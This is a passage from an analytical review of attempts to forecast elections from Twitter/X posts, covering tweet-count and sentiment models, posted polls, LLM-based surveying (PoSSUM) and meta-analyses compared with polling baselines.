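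His baseline was that the party holding a seat would keep it. The table compares this with the version of the model that he trained to pick winners:

| Districts | Number | Model right | Holding party won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, held by Democrats | 200 | 86% | 69% |
| 2010, held by Republicans | 113 | 99% | 98% |
| 2012, held by Democrats | 159 | 85% | 90% |
| 2012, held by Republicans | 189 | 90% | 91% |
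| 2012, new districts with no incumbent | 21 | 67% | – |

In 2010 the model called about 284 of the 313 races correctly, 35 more than the baseline. Huberty describes this as an out-of-sample test, but the test data came from the same election as the training data. In 2012, in the 348 districts that a party was defending, it called about 305 correctly and the baseline about 315. He had released his code beforehand and published the forecasts every day of the campaign, so he could not quietly adjust them. (He did correct a programming error in the last few days' forecasts afterwards.)

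The 2010 success was so large in large part because of that year's politics. Republicans gained 63 seats, so predicting that the party holding each seat would keep it worked unusually badly in Democratic districts. A model that could identify vulnerable Democrats could do much better than that rule. In 2012 there was no such wave, so the possible improvement was far smaller.

He also tested tweet counts and word-list sentiment in the same way, each combined with the party's vote at the previous election. The equation for counts, fitted to 2010, was

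Republican vote = 22.0 + 0.62 × (previous Republican vote) + 5.39 × (Republican share of tweets, from 0 to 1)

For a district where the Republican had 50 percent last time and has half the tweets now, the equation predicts 22.0 + 31.0 + 2.7, or 55.7 percent. Most of the extra 5.7 points comes from the Republican wave of 2010, which is built into the fitted constants. Applied to 2012, the equation would still predict a wave, although Democratic candidates won slightly more votes nationally that year than Republican ones. The same swing affected all 298 districts used in the fit, so no test within 2010 could have shown that it was temporary.

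Tweets added very little to either forecast. On the 2010 data, the count model's typical error was 9.20 points with tweets and 9.31 without, and the sentiment model's was 7.33 with tweets and 7.43 without. Both tweet measures were statistically significant, as in DiGrazia's study, but in 2012 the models forecast about as well without tweets as with them. In races where the winner had less than 55 percent of the two-party vote, the count model picked 63 percent of the winners in 2010 and 53 percent, barely better than chance, in 2012.

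One likely reason tweet counts look useful is that they partly measure incumbency. In Democratic-held districts in 2012, the median Democrat had 585 tweets and the median Republican 164. Incumbents get more attention and usually win, so a tweet count can pick most winners without containing any information about the campaign.

*Can we vote with our tweet?* (Huberty, 2015) extended the argument to Germany and other democracies. Huberty concluded that every known method based on social media had failed when used to forecast a future election, and he blamed the nature of social media rather than the methods. His first claim is a little too sweeping, as some forecasts from the United Kingdom and Greece show. The second goes beyond what his 2012 test can prove, because none of his models corrected for the difference between Twitter users and voters.

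Pollsters also struggle to correct for past errors. By 2024 most of them believed that they had "factored in" their earlier underestimates of Trump, according to *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025), but they underestimated him again. A model of Twitter language also depends on words keeping their meaning between elections, whereas pollsters ask new people the same question each time.

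### Publishing first

In 2011 Metaxas and colleagues proposed standards for predicting elections from social media. As Huberty summarises them, forecasters should publish before the vote, explain how the method works and compare it with a sensible baseline, which is almost never random chance. Publishing before the vote prevents researchers from making choices to fit the result. It also prevents them from dropping a method that fails, provided that somebody keeps a list of everyone who made a forecast.

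One of the earliest advance forecasts came from outside universities. Tweetminster, a British website that helped people find and follow politicians on Twitter, tried to forecast the UK general election of 6 May 2010. It identified the most talked-about candidate in each constituency and worked out national vote shares from there. Research Live's *The future... in 140 characters or less*, an article in a market research magazine, reported the forecast during the campaign, and Tweetminster itself called the project experimental. These are its figures in points, with the result for Great Britain, the area that pollsters cover:

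| | Conservative | Labour | Liberal Democrat | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast during the campaign | 35 | 32 | 23 | 10 |
| Final forecast | 35 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| Result | 36.9 | 29.7 | 23.6 | 9.8 |

Research Live's *Tweetminster buzzing over election prediction* put the average error of Tweetminster's final forecast at 1.75 points. That matched the pollsters Ipsos MORI, Populus and Harris, and beat five others, including YouGov. Tweetminster called its results "too accurate to be accounted for by chance or coincidence".

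One national result is weak evidence for that claim, and Tweetminster's forecast from earlier in the campaign was closer than its final one, with an average error of about 1.25 points. Between the two forecasts, the first televised debates between the party leaders made the Liberal Democrat leader, Nick Clegg, briefly very popular. Tweetminster's figure for the party rose from 23% to 27%, but the party won 23.6%. Most final polls also overestimated its share.

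The constituency forecasts were much worse. Tweetminster picked the winner in 69 percent of them, but assuming that every seat would stay with the party that held it would have been right in about four in five. It had more than two million tweets nationally but an average of only 677 for each constituency. In Luton South it predicted a win for Esther Rantzen, a well-known television presenter, who came fourth. The national figures were based on hundreds of these local forecasts, so they were accurate only because many of the errors cancelled out.

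### The UK election of 2015

Five years later, two academic groups published Twitter forecasts before the UK election of 7 May 2015. The polls pointed to a near tie and a parliament with no majority, but the Conservatives won by 6.5 points and gained a majority.

Pete Burnap and colleagues at the universities of Cardiff and Manchester used tweets and the parties' previous support, but no polls. Their paper, *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015), went online the day before the vote and used sentiment scores from 13.9 million tweets. The other group was Tsakalidis and colleagues at Warwick, with partners at City University London and a Greek research institute. They updated the kind of model they had used for the European elections of 2014, which combines tweet features with polls, and released a new forecast every day. Euro2day carried the one from two days before the vote:

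| | Conservative | Labour | UKIP | Liberal Democrat | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnap and colleagues | 29.3 | 28.3 | 23.8 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Warwick group, 5 May | 33.5 | 33.1 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| Polls, approximately | 34 | 33 | 13 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Result | 36.9 | 30.4 | 12.6 | 7.9 | |

The polling figures for the two main parties come from the BBC's average on the eve of the vote, which Shephard reports. Those for UKIP and the Liberal Democrats are the typical late figures given by Fletcher and Schifferes, two members of the Warwick group's team at City University.

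Burnap and colleagues gave UKIP, which campaigned to leave the European Union, nearly twice its real share. Tweet counts had also overestimated the German Pirates and the AfD. Burnap's model gave the Scottish National Party 9.2 percent of the UK vote and 9 seats, but the party won 4.7 percent and 56 seats. It stands only in Scotland, and the model could not locate the tweets. The model forecast 306 seats for Labour and 286 for the Conservatives, according to Cardiff University's *Twitter helps predict hung parliament*, but they won 232 and 331.

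The journal version, *140 characters to victory?* (2016), still calls Twitter a useful forecasting tool because the model ranked the top three parties correctly. The polls also ranked them correctly, with a quarter of the model's average error. The paper's explanation of the model's failure is more convincing. Labour supporters were probably more active on Twitter, and a forecast for regional parties needs tweets with locations.

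The Warwick group had better reason to be confident, because they had already published forecasts for Greece's 2014 European vote and January 2015 general election before the results were known. Tsakalidis said in the University of Warwick's *Can we predict our political future?* that their average error in the general election was 0.5 points, lower than in any of 31 recent polls or the three exit polls. A forecast only as good as a typical poll would beat all 31 recent polls about one time in 32, so this was a real success. Beating the polling average would have been more striking, since that is the fairer baseline for a model that uses polls as an input.

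On the day of the British vote, the team said its forecasts could be more accurate than the polls, according to *Computer scientists use Twitter to predict UK general election result* (2015), a press release. DataIQ reported that the model's forecast that afternoon was 34 percent for Labour (range 31.9 to 36.3) and 33 percent for the Conservatives (range 31.1 to 35.5). Both parties' actual vote shares fell outside these ranges. The forecast was off by an average of 3.75 points for the two parties, compared with 2.75 for the BBC's average of polls, and it wrongly put Labour ahead.

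The model had done slightly better two days earlier, when it put the Conservatives just in front. The team had argued that tweets would be especially useful in the last days, when most polling has stopped, but the forecast moved away from the result. New polls may have caused part of this shift. Tweets could have contributed too, because mentions of Labour had overtaken those of the Conservatives at the start of May, after the party leaders took questions on television. Fletcher and Schifferes write that the team thought this might be the start of a late swing to Labour. The surge faded before election day, and they concluded that any late swing to the Conservatives probably did not show up on Twitter.

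An inquiry for the British polling industry later attributed most of the polls' error to unrepresentative samples, which contained too many Labour voters. The model was fitted to those polls and had the same error. Both the polls and the model were more accurate in Greece.

Publishing in advance made the British failure visible. Someone who tested the method only on past elections could have left out the United Kingdom, and the two Greek forecasts alone would have made the method look reliable. The Cardiff and Manchester team also presented its forecast at a London School of Economics conference alongside those of 11 other academic groups, so nobody could later overlook the bad ones. All 12 wrongly expected a parliament with no majority, an example of how errors are often correlated across forecasters, as they are across states.

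### Since 2024

Advance forecasts of vote share from posts on X have been rare in recent elections, and the main ones for 2024 used surveyed X users. Budzynska and Gajewska (2024), in *Predicting the winner of the US 2024 elections using trust analytics*, instead used a trained classifier to find social media comments on the character of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then tracked the ratio of trust to distrust from week to week. They described a tight race and correctly predicted that Trump would win. The paper is dated November 2024, the month of the election, so it may not have come out before the vote. It also gives no vote shares, so its error in points can't be compared with that of the polls.

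No forecast of the November 2026 midterms that used X posts to predict vote share seems to have attracted notice. Public debate focused on polls and prediction markets, where people bet on results. Two days before the vote, Croucher (2026), in *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*, reported that Democrats led by 8.2 points in RealClearPolling's average for the national House vote. Traders on Kalshi, one of the largest markets, gave them a 92 percent chance of winning the House and a 69 percent chance of winning the Senate. Several political scientists told Croucher that the markets mostly reflect the polls. The markets therefore have much the same weakness as a tweet model trained on polls, although traders can also use other information. The day after the vote, Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reported that the markets had been better than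 late polls at identifying the winners of several key races.

Cost probably also helps explain the shortage of forecasts. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and collecting millions of posts now costs far more than it cost researchers in 2010 or 2020. Some groups may also have made forecasts privately and not published the ones that failed.

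## Who posts on X, and what correcting for it achieves

The two best-documented forecasts from X in 2024 both started with people who did not resemble the electorate and adjusted for the difference. One used the informal polls that users post, and the other used a language model to guess users' votes from their posts. How much such an adjustment can achieve depends on how people on X differ from voters, and those differences have changed a lot since 2022.

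### Users and posters

*Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025), a Pew report, found that 21 percent of US adults used X and 10 percent used it daily. Daily use was more common among men (15 percent) than women (6 percent), so about seven in ten daily users were men. It was also more common among people under 30 (18 percent) than among those 65 or over (4 percent).

Mellon and Prosser (2017) had found similar gaps in Britain. In a random sample of the population, Twitter users differed from everyone else in turnout and vote choice as well as in age, gender and education. In the 2015 election, Twitter users voted Labour over Conservative by 37 percent to 31, while other people voted Conservative over Labour by 38 to 31, according to Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible*. A forecaster who knew only how every Twitter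 user would vote would have put Labour 6 points ahead in an election that the Conservatives won by 6.5. Twitter users' lean to the left had grown by 2017.

Tweets are even less representative than Twitter users, because some users post far more than others, as the sociologist Grant Blank pointed out in an interview for the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2026) estimated the size of this effect from the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey that asks people how they voted and how often they post about politics. Törnberg weighted respondents by how often they posted, from 20 for several times a day to 0 for never, and then compared the posts of Democratic and Republican voters.

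In 2020, Democratic voters' share of posts on Twitter was about 56 points larger than Republican voters' share. By 2024, the gap had swung by about 73 points, giving Republicans a modest lead. The exact figures are uncertain because the weights are rough and few respondents post often, but an error in the weights is unlikely to have produced a change that large. Users as a whole also became more Republican, but were still slightly more Democratic than Republican in 2024.

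Very little of this swing came from people changing their votes. Total posting fell by almost half, because Democrats and non-voters posted much less while Republicans posted about as much as before. If Törnberg's figures are right, the Republican share of the two parties' posts rose from about 22 to 58 percent, while Trump's share of the two-party vote rose from 47.7 to 50.8 percent. People who post often are also more interested in politics than most voters, and they like their own party and dislike the other one more strongly.

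### What changed after 2022

Elon Musk relaxed some of Twitter's content rules after buying it in October 2022. Republicans now view the platform far more favourably than Democrats do, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site’s politics*. Gottfried and Park report that the share of Democrats using it fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 19 percent in 2025, while the share of Republicans rose from 20 to 24 percent. Törnberg found a slight Democratic lead among users in 2024, which may differ from the 2025 figures because the survey was earlier and grouped people by vote rather than party.

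Many accounts that post about American politics do not belong to American voters. Even before the sale, only about a fifth of tweets came from the United States. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024) cites this figure from a study of all 375 million tweets that 40 million accounts sent in one 24-hour period. In November 2025, X began to show the country where an account is based, and several popular accounts that supported Trump turned out to be in other countries, though the locations can be wrong. It is hard to say whether automated accounts have become more common, partly because outside researchers have lost much of the data they used to look for them.

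Many of the older studies depended on free access to data, which Twitter ended in 2023. Cerina (2025) reports in *PoSSUM* that in 2024 the basic plan cost $100 for 10,000 posts and could search only the previous seven days. At that price, the 171 million tweets that Bovet and colleagues used for 2016 would cost $1.7 million, and Caballero's 884,391 would cost about $8,800. Researchers on the basic plan also have to search for particular words and cannot draw a random sample of a day's posts. Grabowicz (2024), in *X Polls Skew Political Realities of US Presidential Elections*, gives the loss of access as one reason for moving from Massachusetts to Dublin, since European Union law now makes it easier for researchers to study large platforms.

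A correction estimated from old Twitter data could therefore be badly wrong on X. In 2020, Democratic voters wrote roughly 78 percent of the two parties' posts, 26 points more than Biden's 52 percent share of the two-party vote. Subtracting those 26 points from the Democrats' share of posts in 2024, about 42 percent, would have given Kamala Harris 16 percent of the vote. Findings that do not depend on which party's voters post more are more likely to hold. One is that post counts are a poor measure of support, which was true when Democrats dominated Twitter and which the New Jersey study found again in 2025, when the Republican had most of the posts.

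### Reweighting by group

Researchers usually try to correct an unrepresentative sample with poststratification, which means sorting the people in it into groups and then reweighting each group to its share of the electorate. The estimate is

Σ (group's share of the electorate) × (support among the group's members in the sample)

Suppose a researcher finds out how 1,000 X users will vote, and 800 of them are under 50:

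| | Share of electorate | Share of sample | Support for A in sample | Support for A among all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 80% | 60% | 55% |
| 50 and over | 60% | 20% | 40% | 50% |

Without correction, A has 56 percent (480 of the younger users and 80 of the older ones). Poststratification gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40, or 48 percent. Each younger user gets a weight of 0.5 and each older user a weight of 3, and these unequal weights make the 1,000 answers only about as precise as 500 equally weighted ones.

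The answer of 48 percent is wrong because X users don't vote like other people of their age. The last column shows that older people on X like A less than other older voters do, and younger ones like A more. The true figure is 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 50, or 52 percent, so the correction has turned an error of 4 points in A's favour into an error of 4 points against A. Reweighting by age cannot fix this, because the sample contains no information about the people of each age who are not on X. The correlation in Meng's formula remains within each age group, which may also be why Gayo-Avello's age weights removed so little of the error in 2008.

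One remedy is to group people by more traits, so that the people in each group are more alike. Past vote is especially useful because most people support the same party as last time. But the number of groups grows quickly. Cerina shows a sample of 1,500 divided by sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote into 435 groups, an average of three or four people each. Multilevel regression and poststratification estimates each small group's support partly from similar groups. For example, if a group of young men who voted for Biden has one member or none, its estimate can draw on data from other young men and other Biden voters.

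X does not publish its users' incomes or past votes, so somebody has to guess them. Pollsters can ask.

### Polls that users post on X

Any X user can post a poll for other users to vote in. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024), a paper from Grabowicz's research team, covers about 13,000 such polls on the 2020 presidential election, with about 20 million votes. Trump averaged 58 percent in these polls and Biden 42, which overestimated Trump's two-party share by about 10 points. The platform's 2016 polls had also predicted a landslide for Trump.

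In 2020, Twitter's polls leaned strongly towards Trump, while its posts leaned even more strongly towards the Democrats. The polls and posts came from different people. The accounts that created the polls were mostly male and pro-Trump, and the accounts that voted in them leaned to the right. Those that liked or retweeted the polls were more than ten times as likely to present themselves as conservative. A researcher therefore cannot measure the lean of one kind of activity on Twitter and assume it holds for the others.

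Some of the votes may not have come from real supporters. Whoever posts a poll can see a private vote count, which is sometimes lower than the public one. Grabowicz calls the difference "questionable votes". The idea that they were bought came from Poland, where the state broadcaster TVP Info reported that 19,539 of the 35,202 votes in its own poll on a presidential debate had been purchased. To test this, the team posted polls that asked people to choose between a potoo (a bird), a walrus and a sheep, and bought votes for them from troll farms. The gap between the public and private counts closely matched the number of votes they had bought.

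The team then asked 984 people who had posted polls in 2020 for their private counts. Only a handful replied, but their polls had about 50 percent more questionable votes before the election than after it. Grabowicz takes this as a sign of deliberate manipulation. The experiment is good evidence that purchased votes produce the gap, but other things may also produce it, and a handful of volunteers is too few to show how common buying poll votes was.

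In 2024 the polls on X were further off than ever. Trump averaged 70 to 75 percent, and a poll by Musk with more than 5 million votes had Trump ahead of Harris, 73.2 to 26.8 percent. Grabowicz's team corrected the average with regression and poststratification, using a language model and programs that estimated the participants' demographic traits and party. The corrected average fluctuated around 50 percent for each candidate.

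Correcting for bias greatly improved the estimates, but the team's claim to have beaten the polls is weaker than it looks. Grabowicz's election-day blog post for UMass Amherst, *Can public support for US presidential candidates be accurately estimated*, mentions only the series around 50 percent. A later version, *Can election results be predicted by correcting biases in social polls*, adds an estimate of 52 percent for Trump and 48 for Harris and calls it more accurate than traditional polls. A footnote says the paragraph containing this estimate was written after election day, although the estimate used polls from before the vote. The paragraph compares the estimate with the count on 7 November, when Trump had 51.7 percent of the votes for the two candidates. In the final count he had 50.8 percent, so the estimate was 1.2 points too high for him and missed the margin by 2.5 points, compared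 with 2.6 for the average national poll.

The figure published before the election, about 50 percent each, was within a point of the result, but predicting a tie without any data would also have come within a point. In each of the last three presidential elections, both candidates finished within 2.5 points of 50 percent of the two-party vote.

### A language model as interviewer

Cerina and Duch took a different approach in 2024 with PoSSUM ("Protocol for Surveying Social-media Users with Multimodal LLMs"), which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to fill in a survey on behalf of X users who never see it. It grew out of their work on the 2020 election, when they paid people to read tweets and guess the writers' traits and votes. *Converting the Twitter API into an Online Panel via Human Intelligence* (Cerina and Duch, 2020) combined those guesses with the paid workers' own answers and reweighted the combined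 data to match voter registration files. Even after they adjusted for age, ethnicity, education, party, past vote and other traits, their estimates differed from FiveThirtyEight's forecast by 4 points, so they moved every estimate 4 points towards Trump. The result was still only as good as the polls behind that forecast, which also underestimated Trump.

PoSSUM doesn't use a shift of this kind. For each poll, Cerina followed the same steps:

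1. Search X for recent posts that name any of the candidates, and separately for posts on topics that are currently popular, such as sport, to find people who care less about politics.
2. Remove accounts with no stated location, then have GPT-4o remove organisations, bots and people outside the United States.
3. Have the model guess each person's sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote, and drop people whose group is already full.
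4. Give the model the rest of the profile and the person's latest posts, and ask it for a full set of answers, including the 2024 vote.
5. Apply multilevel regression and poststratification, using census data and the 2020 results.

Small changes in a prompt can change a language model's answer, so Cerina asked the model about the vote in four ways and took the most common answer. Cerina also had the model rate, from 0 to 100, how speculative its answer was.

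Cerina and Duch published the first estimates during the campaign. In mid-August they had Trump ahead by 47.2 percent to 46.4, and in early September Harris was ahead by 47.6 to 46.8. The final poll, from 17 to 26 October, used just over 1,050 users. It had Harris ahead by about 2 points nationally, and Trump won by 1.5. On the margin, the errors of PoSSUM and its rivals were:

| Forecast of the 2024 national vote | Error on the margin |
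|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 result | 5.9 points |
| YouGov, a large online pollster | 4.0 |
| PoSSUM, final poll | 3.3 |
| Average national poll (two-party margin) | 2.6 |
| Corrected polls from X, 52 to 48 | 2.5 |
| RealClearPolitics average | 1.6 |
| A tie | 1.5 |

PoSSUM was more accurate than YouGov, which Cerina chose for comparison. But it was somewhat less accurate than individual polls were on average, and its error was twice that of the polling average. It also overestimated two minor candidates, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Cornel West, by 3 points or more in the average state.

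PoSSUM's state forecasts picked the winner in 50 of 51 contests, counting Washington, DC, and missed only Nevada. Adding PoSSUM's own national swing of 2.5 points toward Trump to every state's 2020 margin also gives 50 correct winners, missing only Michigan. Copying the 2020 winners would have got 45 right, because six states changed sides. Those six were the states Biden had won most narrowly, so almost any national swing to Trump of a few points would have flipped them together.

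PoSSUM's typical error in predicting a state's margin was 7.3 points, while copying each state's margin from 2020 would have missed by about 5. PoSSUM did better than the copied margins in the seven most competitive states, with a typical error of about 3 points compared with nearly 4. Its uncertainty ranges were too narrow. They should have contained 90 percent of the results but contained 61 percent.

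Cerina also compared PoSSUM with each pollster in the states where both had estimates. PoSSUM's typical error was 3.3 points smaller than CNN's and 1.1 smaller than YouGov's, but 1.4 points larger than Emerson College's and 2.2 larger than AtlasIntel's. Cerina argues that the comparison favours the pollsters because they choose the states they know best. But it uses each pollster's latest poll since 25 July, so some of those polls may have been weeks older than PoSSUM's.

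### What the posts contributed

PoSSUM reweights its sample to match the 2020 vote, so if everyone voted the same way again, it would reproduce Biden's 4.5-point lead. It measured 2.5 points of the 5.9-point swing to Trump, and the posts can have contributed at most those 2.5 points to its estimate.

Some of this accuracy may come from what the language model learned in training. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before the campaign, but by then national polls already had Trump about level with Biden. Cerina suspects that the training data also caused the errors on Kennedy and West, who had looked stronger in 2023 than they did by election day. Cerina also says the model might have done just as well using only people's demographic traits, without their posts, but did not test this. That test would be equivalent to removing the tweets from a model that combines them with polls.

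Of the 4,982 users in the five polls, 2,814 had at least one trait that the model rated as highly speculative, meaning that their profile and posts contained almost no information about it. Removing these users made the forecast worse. Cerina concludes that the model's guesses contained useful knowledge from its training, but acknowledges that the smaller sample probably also hurt the forecast. If the model's general knowledge did improve the forecast, then part of PoSSUM's accuracy did not come from X.

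Reweighting can also fail when the model guesses users' traits wrongly. Pollsters found a swing of 18.9 points to Trump among Hispanic voters, but PoSSUM found only 1.1. Cerina thinks the model may have relied on stereotypes and classified many Hispanic Trump supporters as white. The remaining Hispanic group would then be mostly Democrats, and weighting it up to its proper size would add to the error. Cerina blames the underestimated swing for the wrong call in Nevada and a large error in Arizona.

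### Can a skewed sample still track change?

Defenders of Twitter data have two replies to the objection that users are unrepresentative. Researchers can reweight them, as Grabowicz and Cerina did, and a skewed group may still change its mind when everyone else does. Mark Pack's *Political views of Twitter users do not match the wider population*, a British political blog post, makes the second argument.

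The 2024 results partly support the first reply. Polls on X overestimated Trump by about 22 points, and reweighting removed about 20 of them. The remaining errors were about the size of an ordinary poll's, so neither project shows that X adds anything to a polling average. Both adjustments also relied on information about the electorate from outside X, including its party loyalties or past votes, and much of the improvement came from that information.

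The second reply holds only if the sample's partisan lean stays constant, and X's has not. Spread evenly over four years, the 73-point swing Törnberg found would be 1.5 points a month, enough to hide or be mistaken for much of the movement in a typical campaign's polls. The change was probably less even, which would make it harder to remove. Reweighting by party would help with this too, but only if the Democrats who stayed active on X changed their minds at the same rate as those who stopped posting.

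Cerina tested whether PoSSUM's estimates rose and fell with the polling average. The probability that the two were positively correlated over time was 18 percent, where 50 percent would mean no evidence either way. For YouGov, it was 38 percent. Cerina calls the test inconclusive, since with only five PoSSUM polls of about 1,000 users each, it had little chance of finding a link.

Grabowicz found more encouraging signs in the corrected polls from X. Support for Harris rose after the televised debate of 10 September, as did her chances in FiveThirtyEight's forecast and on two prediction markets, and the four series moved together in October. In August and September, however, FiveThirtyEight favoured Harris while the corrected polls showed the race about even. The other three series also measure the chance of winning rather than vote share. Grabowicz thought it unlikely that all the matches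 were accidental but called for more research. He compared the series by eye, on a few chosen events, without the placebo tests that discredited earlier correlations.

Nobody seems to have repeated PoSSUM for the 2026 midterms. The closest recent work, *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), uses a language model to infer votes from demographic profiles without any social media posts, partly because platform data has selection bias. Cerina thinks an exact repeat of the 2024 polls is impossible, because OpenAI has changed GPT-4o since then and newer models may have learned the 2024 result in training. Polling a new election would avoid the second problem, and running the model with and without the users' posts would show how much the posts contribute.

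## What reviews of many studies find

Even a repeat of PoSSUM with and without the users' posts would cover only one election. Several researchers have tried to overcome this limit by combining results from dozens of studies, so that the quirks of individual elections might average out. They agree that forecasts from social media have been less accurate than polls. Their collections provide much weaker evidence about which way of using tweets works best.

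### Early forecasts against the last result

The early studies reported how far their forecasts missed, but rarely how hard the election was to predict. In the 2013 review, Gayo-Avello therefore calculated how far a forecaster would have missed by copying the previous result, and compared this with the errors of tweet counts and sentiment scores. These are the errors, as MAE in points:

| Election | Copy of the previous result | Tweet counts | Sentiment |
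|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (selected states) | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | – |
| US Senate, 2010 (six races) | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | – |
| Dutch senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 |

Tweet counts predicted vote share more accurately than the previous election's result in three elections and less accurately in three. Where tweet counts did better, their error was 0.7 to 2.1 points smaller, but in the two American elections it was 8 and 10 points larger. Across all six elections, the average error was 7.7 points for tweet counts and 5.1 for the previous result. The better result for tweet counts in Germany depends on leaving out the Pirate Party. Gayo-Avello notes that other researchers who repeated the method also counted only the major parties.

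Beating the previous election's result as a predictor can also be easy. In Ireland, the governing party, Fianna Fáil, lost more than half of its vote share in 2011, so any forecast that accounted for its troubles would have been more accurate than repeating the 2007 result. Tweet counts were more accurate than the 2007 result, but their error was still more than three times that of the polls. In Singapore, where the law bans polls before an election, the natural benchmark was the previous result, and tweet counts failed to beat it.

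Sentiment scores predicted better than the previous election's result in three of the four elections where researchers tried them, but two of those three findings are doubtful. The Irish figure of 3.67 measures how well the model fit the polls, and against the votes the model did slightly worse than plain tweet counts. The Dutch forecast also used polls, and it too did worse than tweet counts. The third finding comes from six Senate races, where the sentiment method picked only three of the six winners.

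All the studies in the review appeared after the elections they discuss, so Gayo-Avello writes that this literature "has not actually made any prediction". Gayo-Avello also found that only two teams limited their tweets to users in the area holding the election, two tried to correct for who uses Twitter, and none removed spam or propaganda.

Two studies, one of American candidates and one of New Zealand candidates, come closer to testing what social media adds. Livne and colleagues predicted the winners of US races in 2010 from facts such as party and incumbency, and were right 81.5 percent of the time. Adding the candidates' own tweets raised this to 83.8 percent, which Gayo-Avello did not consider a noticeable improvement. Phillips and colleagues describe a similar study of New Zealand's 2011 election by Cameron and colleagues. The candidate with more Facebook friends won only 16.7 percent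 of the races, while a model based on incumbency and similar facts was right in 88.1 percent. Adding the Facebook data raised this to 90.5 percent.

### An average over 74 studies

In *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data*, Skoric, Liu and Jaidka (2020) pooled the results of 74 published studies and found that social media forecasts were on average less accurate than surveys. Many studies made several predictions, so the pool contains 232 estimates with an MAE and 205 with an R-squared. Skoric and colleagues grouped the estimates by method. They classified mentions of a candidate as a structural feature, along with likes, retweets and followers, so the tweet counts in earlier sections belong to the structural group.

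| Method | Average MAE (points) | Estimates | Average R-squared | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment from a lexicon | 6.4 | 30 | 0.69 | 14 |
| Sentiment from machine learning | 3.6 | 74 | 0.41 | 51 |
| Structural features | 5.0 | 103 | 0.62 | 114 |
| Lexicon sentiment plus structure | 4.8 | 5 | 0.61 | 22 |
| Machine-learning sentiment plus structure | 2.1 | 20 | 0.82 | 4 |

In the pooled studies, predictions from social media missed vote share by 4.8 points on average and poll results by 3.9. National polls in the United States usually miss each candidate's share by 1 to 1.5 points. The comparison is rough because the studies cover many countries and some small races that are harder to poll, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap of more than 3 points.

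The 2.1-point average for machine learning combined with structural features is the most encouraging in the pool, but the least certain among the larger groups. Skoric and colleagues print a measure of spread beside each average, and it shrinks as the number of estimates grows, as a standard error does. If it is a standard error, it is about 0.9 for the 2.1 and about 0.5 for the 3.6-point average for machine learning alone. The difference between the two averages is then 1.5 points with a standard error of about 1.05, and chance would produce a gap that large about 15 percent of the time. The evidence for a gap between machine learning and lexicons is much stronger, because that gap is 2.8 points, or about three standard errors.

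The best group's average error is also uncertain in the conference version of the work, *Social Media and Electoral Predictions* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2019), which covered 45 studies. The table gives an average of 2.09 points from eight estimates, but the text gives 3.08. Across all methods in that version, the errors averaged 4.5 points with a standard deviation of 4.2, so the average is a poor guide to how far the next forecast will miss.

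### Why the two measures rank methods differently

Lexicons rank last of the five methods by mean absolute error (MAE) but second by R-squared, while machine-learning sentiment drops from second to last. R-squared here measures the fit of a line relating the forecasts to the results.

| | Result (%) | Forecast (%) | MAE | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five parties in one election | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 55, 30, 10, 5, 0 | 6.0 | 0.97 |
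| One party in four close races | 48, 49, 51, 52 | 50, 47, 49, 54 | 2.0 | 0.38 |

The first forecast scores well because it separates the big parties from the small ones, and the second scores badly because the four results hardly differ. A method would therefore get a high R-squared if researchers happened to try it mostly in multi-party elections, and a low one if they tried it in close races or on steady polls.

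The conference version of the review left out studies that predicted polls, and machine-learning sentiment had an average R-squared of 0.60. The 2020 version included those studies, and the average fell to 0.41. One would expect such a drop if many of those polls barely moved.

The two columns also come from partly different studies, because few researchers report both measures. For example, a lexicon study with a large error may not report an R-squared. MAE is still the better guide to a vote-share forecast, although it can favour methods tested in elections with many tiny parties. Skoric and colleagues asked researchers to report results in a more standard way.

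### Eighty studies since 2020

Twitter sentiment has not matched or beaten national polls at predicting vote share, judging by *From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts* (Maruyama and Digiampietri, 2026). Maruyama and Digiampietri searched three databases for work published between 2020 and 2025 and kept 80 of the 448 papers they found. These cover elections in 31 countries, but 27 of the studies deal with the United States, 15 with India and 7 with Indonesia, and South Africa is the only African country. Twitter accounts for 53 of the 66 uses of a social media platform in these studies.

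According to Maruyama and Digiampietri, 34 of the studies predict vote share and another 34 predict only the winner. The studies measure their success in many ways, and some use more than one:

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| MAE | 27 |
| Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly | 24 |
| A comparison with the result in words or graphs | 21 |
| Root mean square error | 10 |
| R-squared | 6 |

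Ten of the 21 studies that make their comparisons in words or graphs list no numerical measure. "Accuracy" is ambiguous too. In one example from Maruyama and Digiampietri, a program classifies the tone of posts with 92.9 percent accuracy, while the forecast built on it picks the right winner in 28 of 29 states. Only the second number measures the forecast, and readers who see "accuracy" in a summary cannot tell which number it refers to.

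Accuracy at picking winners can also look impressive when it isn't compared with a baseline. Maruyama and Digiampietri cite Qorib and Kim's 2024 study of the 2020 US election, in which removing false messages raised accuracy from 74.51 to 86.27 percent. Those percentages match 38 and 44 correct answers out of 51, the 50 states plus Washington, DC. If that is what they measure, the improved model did worse than predicting that each would vote as it did in 2016, which would have got 46 right.

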